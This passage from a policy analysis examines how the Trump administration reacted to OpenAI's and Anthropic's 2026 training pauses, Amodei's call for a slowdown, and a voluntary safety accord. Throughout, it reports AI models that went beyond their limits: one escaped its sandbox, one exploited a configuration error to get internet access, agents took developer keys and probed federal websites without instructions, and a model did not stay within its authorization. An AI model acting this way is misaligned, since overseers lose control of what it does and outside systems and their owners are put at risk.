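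The DPA has a stronger remedy, in a section that doesn't lapse with the others. If the president finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense, he can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement, and those who follow it have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. The attorney general must first certify that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The act counts the protection of critical infrastructure as national defense, so an agreement to hold back models that can break into power grids might qualify. An agreement based on a general fear of advanced AI would fit less easily, and either agreement would need approval from a president who wants AI dominance.

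### Pricing a halt

The race premise can be tested by measuring the technical lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on which Epoch estimate is used. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Suppose a frontier lab that would have improved steadily by *r* points per year halts completely for *t* years and never makes up the lost progress, while the other labs keep improving at that same rate. The halted lab loses *r* × *t* points. If the country's position is the score of its best lab, the country loses that amount or the halted lab's lead over the next American lab, whichever is smaller, because the next lab takes over once it catches up.

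| Loss in index points | Two-week halt | Three-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| The lab that halts | 0.5 to 0.6 | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| The country, if another American lab is level | 0 | 0 |
| The country, if the next American lab is 1 point behind | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 |
| The country, if every American lab halts | 0.5 to 0.6 | 3.5 to 3.8 |

A two-week halt would set the lab back about half a point, which is close to the limit of what the index can measure. Epoch's figure for one older model, OpenAI's o1, changed by 0.4 between two editions. A three-month halt would be a serious loss, since customers would notice a competitor's model that was more than 3 points better. But a rival 1 point behind would catch up in about 25 days and then pull ahead for the rest of the halt. On this measure, calling a lone halt a gift to China makes sense only if no other American lab is close. A close rival was a realistic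 assumption in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had models of similar ability.

If every American lab halted for three months, the country would lose three months of the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that federal testers estimated. A government that believed it was in an AI race would have good reason to care far more about a coordinated slowdown than about one lab's pause, however long that pause lasted.

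As with the lead over China, the actual loss depends on what the lab's staff do during the halt and on whether the halted model would have sped up their research. The rival might also slow down if it no longer felt pressure to hurry. The index also leaves out revenue, which the country keeps when customers move to another American lab.

The effect of a halt on government users is the hardest to estimate, because they can't switch models as quickly as the index implies. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its systems, it allowed 180 days, even though Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. A halt that withdrew a model from military users could therefore leave them without an adequate replacement for months, even if the country's best score stayed the same.

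## How the administration responded when labs paused in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work for safety reasons. Administration officials did not publicly demand that either company resume. They objected much more strongly when the heads of the labs proposed slowing down together and asked the government to help.

### The halts and their causes

OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside computers. The company paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause was partial. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed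 its largest planned run until 28 August.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic described a narrower halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practices on.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Ruwitch (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, reported that the Hugging Face hack was one of the incidents that prompted it, and that Amodei feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He wanted labs to admit independent auditors and committed Anthropic to doing so. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI division quickly agreed with him in public, but none of them announced that a particular training run would stop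 because of the essay.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had found developer keys for Education Department data and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere without instructions. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional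 safeguards", and expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its own test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

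On 28 September OpenAI said it had delayed the release of its latest model because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. In internal tests the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

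OpenAI halted each time because agents had gone beyond their instructions, a fault that testers can look for. Amodei had a broader concern, that the technology was advancing too fast for people to keep it safe. This difference affected how officials responded.

### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about the proposed slowdown. He said that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but accused "negative forces" of raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

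The next day he declared more bluntly that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", and wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Hours later he phoned in to a live event held by *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world.

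The day after the second pause became public, Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". In the remarks Condon quotes, he neither criticized OpenAI for stopping nor asked it to start again. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth of a technology" he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Trump's promise not to restrain companies did not conflict with OpenAI's decision to restrain itself.

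Trump's reasoning about China differed from Vance's a year earlier. Vance had told Douthat that a pause would be dangerous if China didn't pause too, which allowed for a pause by both countries. Trump met President Xi in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But he said afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

Officials therefore never found out whether China would agree to slow down. Sacks thought it very unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Ruwitch that Chinese companies would follow the lead of their government, which has its own interest in AI safety and would dread a Chinese model attacking a critical Chinese system. This suggests that Beijing might accept limits on dangerous behavior by AI agents, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a slower pace while it was behind.

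### "Go ahead", but not together

Sacks answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September in a post on X, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. By then he was an outside adviser who co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He wrote that people might be surprised by his response to the idea of pacing the frontier, which was "go ahead". If the labs' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he told them, "I support your decision to be responsible."

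In the rest of the post, Sacks set conditions on that support. He told the two men to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", or that they needed a government approval process. He said that demanding such a process as a condition of slowing down would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". He concluded that if they didn't slow down, the whole thing had been a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

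He also argued that the labs had selfish reasons to be careful. They would face large product-liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face hack, he thought, giving up some power for reliability was good business. His point holds for short halts over a known fault, such as OpenAI's pauses. It is weaker for a long slowdown, because customers notice when a rival releases a better model but not when a slower pace prevents a disaster. A July statement signed by senior employees at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Stanciuc, 1,134 lab employees signed a letter that month asking the government to build the means to pace development.

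Sacks responded to that pressure by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly, so nobody else was close enough to exploit a slowdown. But each could still exploit a slowdown by the other. If the two companies didn't want superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply "agree not to build it". Antitrust law restricts this kind of agreement between dominant competitors to hold back a product, and in the same post he had ridiculed their request for an exemption. Perhaps he meant only that each company should make its own choice, but that would leave the competitive pressure as it was.

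The post is also hard to reconcile with what he had said in June. On 8 June he warned against strict regulation because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By that estimate, if every American lab had stopped for 11 days, the country would have lost 4 to 6 percent of its lead. A complete six-month halt at the two labs he called the frontier would have used up two-thirds or more of it, unless other American labs caught up with them. He said in September that the two labs were free to slow down and give up some of their lead, but in an interview that week he objected to a general pause. If "we just pause all development, they will race ahead", he said of China in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

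In that interview Sacks put responsibility on the developers: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He said a company that couldn't make its products safe should "step aside for people who can". He expected another company to continue the work, so he could approve of one company's halt and still want the country to hurry.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a similar line on Fox News on 20 September. The Chinese site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reports that he said a company which believes its technology is unsafe should just stop, and that nobody needs to force it. He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before. OpenAI's second pause began the same day but became public five days later. Kratsios had set no conditions about a company's size, its place in the race or how long it stopped.

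Neither man offered to help the labs coordinate, which they couldn't do alone. Amodei had written that it would be useful for the government to mediate that coordination, "or at least enable" it. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a California federal court, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses the executives' statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

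According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Sacks took the same position. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement to limit output, particularly when no lab committed to a pace. The suit still makes it riskier for executives to discuss slowing down, and the government could have reduced that risk by publishing its view of what the labs may agree to.

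### The division among advisers

Trump's advisers disagreed in private. In the months after the fight over the May order on model testing, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss AI risks, according to the Hindustan Times. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, often pushed for more scrutiny. Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could disrupt the banks. An official described Anthropic's Mythos model as a "red flashing light" inside the administration.

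Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged Trump to keep regulation light. Their most important success that summer was against a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, for an industry-funded standards body modeled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump they disliked the idea, partly because it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump didn't approve it. In August Sacks had called the plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that China would win if the government adopted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring collection of his remarks.

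Public agreement on slowing down had resolved little, as Musk's position shows. He endorsed Amodei's call in September, but private objections that he and others had raised helped stall the industry regulator. White House officials complained, with some reason, of mixed messages from AI executives.

Vance publicly sided with the skeptics. He felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies asking the government to regulate them, and called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse". He also said the administration had some concerns and wanted to regulate smartly. He was among the officials worried about attacks on local water and power systems. The two camps disagreed about rules for the labs, but no reported argument between them was about whether OpenAI should have paused.

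### The accord, the trade commission and Clayton's task force

Trump combined the two camps' preferences in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, backed by outside auditors and board committees. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation. Scripps News reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

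None of those commitments concerns the pace of development, which probably helped to get all six signatures, because the companies disagreed about pace. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, which Nvidia and Meta had not supported, as Huo reported in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*. The accord gives an auditor a reason to ask whether a model is behaving safely, but it doesn't commit a company to stop if the model isn't.

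The controls address the faults that made OpenAI stop. According to CNA, the signatories agreed at a 3 December meeting with officials to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor models' alignment, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If the controls work, companies should catch such behavior sooner and might need fewer or shorter halts.

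The day after the signing, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The commission can examine whether a lab's public safety claims were true. Axios (September 2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and so before OpenAI's first pause, which means the halts can't have caused it. The commission could still use what a lab says while halting as evidence, since a lab that says it stopped because its safeguards failed has admitted the failure.

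Trump promised a task force and an "AI czar" on 19 September, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). Its recommendations on federal oversight of AI are due around the start of February 2027.

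Clayton's formal duties include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. A lab that halted would be dealing with his task force, which is charged with both containing dangerous models and keeping America in the lead. One of the task force's leaders was investigating the industry.

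The force changed its approach to the labs within weeks. In October it warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. By mid-November its officials were recommending that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Shorouk News' Arabic account of a Bloomberg report. Officials thought the old standards for acting after an incident might discourage companies from sharing important information. The force also discussed reporting protocols.

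The change matters for a lab that halts because such a lab usually has an incident to explain, and reporting it is safer if the lab expects help rather than a penalty. But the recommendation is for federal agencies and does not stop a state from suing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

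### Did any lab pay for halting?

The published record from August to early December contains no case of the federal government penalizing a lab for pausing training or withholding a model, whether by canceling a contract, using the Defense Production Act or applying a supply-chain label. The Pentagon applied its label to Anthropic months before the summer's halts, over the company's limits on military use.

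The federal agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had probed mostly reassured the public. An SEC spokesman said that nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Education Department reported no sign that its website had been affected. Neither agency criticized the company in the statements Condon quotes. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

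Trump's treatment of the executives also suggests that halting did them little harm. He had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, two weeks after describing people who wanted a slowdown as negative forces. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended the White House lunch on 29 September, a day after his company announced it was holding back its model. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the accord.

The administration also gave labs little praise for pausing. Sacks came closest when he said in advance that he would support a decision to slow down. The administration offered no reward for halting, such as an antitrust assurance or protection from rivals, and officials said little in public about OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. It made that decision two days after signing an accord that required an outside auditor, and three months before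 the deadline for hiring one.

### The record against the four readings

Officials' responses included all four interpretations from the previous section: a private decision, a security fix, a bid for rules and a gift to China. Sacks used versions of all four in one post. Officials chose among them mainly based on what the lab was asking for.

| What happened | How officials responded | Closest reading |
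|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training in August | No reported penalty; Sacks later called such restraint good business | Private decision |
| Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown | Trump rejected it, citing China | Gift to China |
| The labs wanted rules and an antitrust waiver | Sacks alleged regulatory capture; Vance, a Trojan horse | Bid for rules |
| OpenAI paused again in September | Agencies reported no harm; Trump refused to brake | Mixed |
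| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Its president lunched with Trump the next day | Private decision |
| Labs' agents broke into other systems | The task force warned them, then proposed limits on liability | Security fix |

The readings overlap more than the table shows. Trump's "brakes" remark came a day after OpenAI announced its pause, but he had been saying similar things for two weeks. The remark may not have been about OpenAI, so I treat that response as mixed.

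Officials tolerated halts that had a specific cause, involved one company and came with no requests to the government. They were hostile to a general slowdown and to requests for rules. The policy's texts would lead one to expect this, but not the response to OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI gave no date for resuming when it announced the pause, yet officials didn't call it a gift to China. The pause lasted 11 days, and another American lab was level with OpenAI, so officials never had to decide how long a pause they would accept.

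### Why officials responded this way

One explanation is that administration officials applied a consistent principle that companies are responsible for their products and may stop, but the government shouldn't make everyone slow down. Sacks's record supports this explanation. He said in May 2025 that Anthropic was exaggerating legitimate worries, and he opposed approval systems in June, August and September 2026. Trump's position on China was equally consistent.

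The administration's actions were less consistent with the principle of leaving companies alone. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer over security concerns. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Officials were willing to accept and even request delays when they thought security required them and they controlled the terms. A rule against slowing the national race, with exceptions for security, explains these actions better.

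The incidents of 2026 better explain what the administration built. Mythos preceded the June order on testing, and the Hugging Face hack increased officials' fear of uncontrollable models. Bloomberg's account links the task force to public concern about catastrophic risk that the administration could no longer ignore. The incidents also gave officials a reason not to complain when OpenAI paused, since they had seen the problem OpenAI was trying to fix. But the incidents don't explain Trump's rhetoric, which was most dismissive just after the worst of them became public.

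The November election may have affected the timing of the accord and the task force, which both came within six weeks of it. An August Pew survey found that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and Sacks told CBS News that political actors had an incentive to amplify fear in an election season. But the president also mocked the public's fears and defended unpopular data centers, which suggests that votes were not his main concern.

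Officials' actions after the 3 November vote don't settle whether their earlier threats were meant for voters. The move from threats to limited liability came after the vote, which fits that explanation, but the task force kept working and set deadlines for the signatories in December. The Justice Department's new task force, announced two days after the vote, is aimed at foreign actors and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects the incoming Democratic majorities to investigate, which could make closeness to Trump look like bad business for the labs.

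Personal access best explains which proposals failed. Sacks stopped the May order with a phone call, and executives who spoke to Trump directly stalled the proposed industry regulator. Huang sat next to the president at the September lunch. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's side, but OpenAI still didn't get the coordinated slowdown its chief executive had endorsed. Some officials were suspicious enough of Sacks to look into whether his investments would gain from blocking regulation. Access explains less about the response to the halts, because no report describes anyone lobbying Trump to punish OpenAI for pausing.

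In November, people on both sides of the argument left their posts. Huang resigned from Nvidia in a scandal over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles as chief of staff, and one of his first tasks was to replace Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The stated reason was that Cairncross lacked the credentials at a time of widespread outages, and his views on AI oversight may have had nothing to do with it. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that Kirsten Davies of the Pentagon had become acting director. Three days later Vedomosti, citing Axios, reported that Clayton would run the office until the Senate confirmed Davies. Clayton will therefore probably write his recommendations on AI oversight while also holding the job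 of Cairncross, who had pressed for more oversight.
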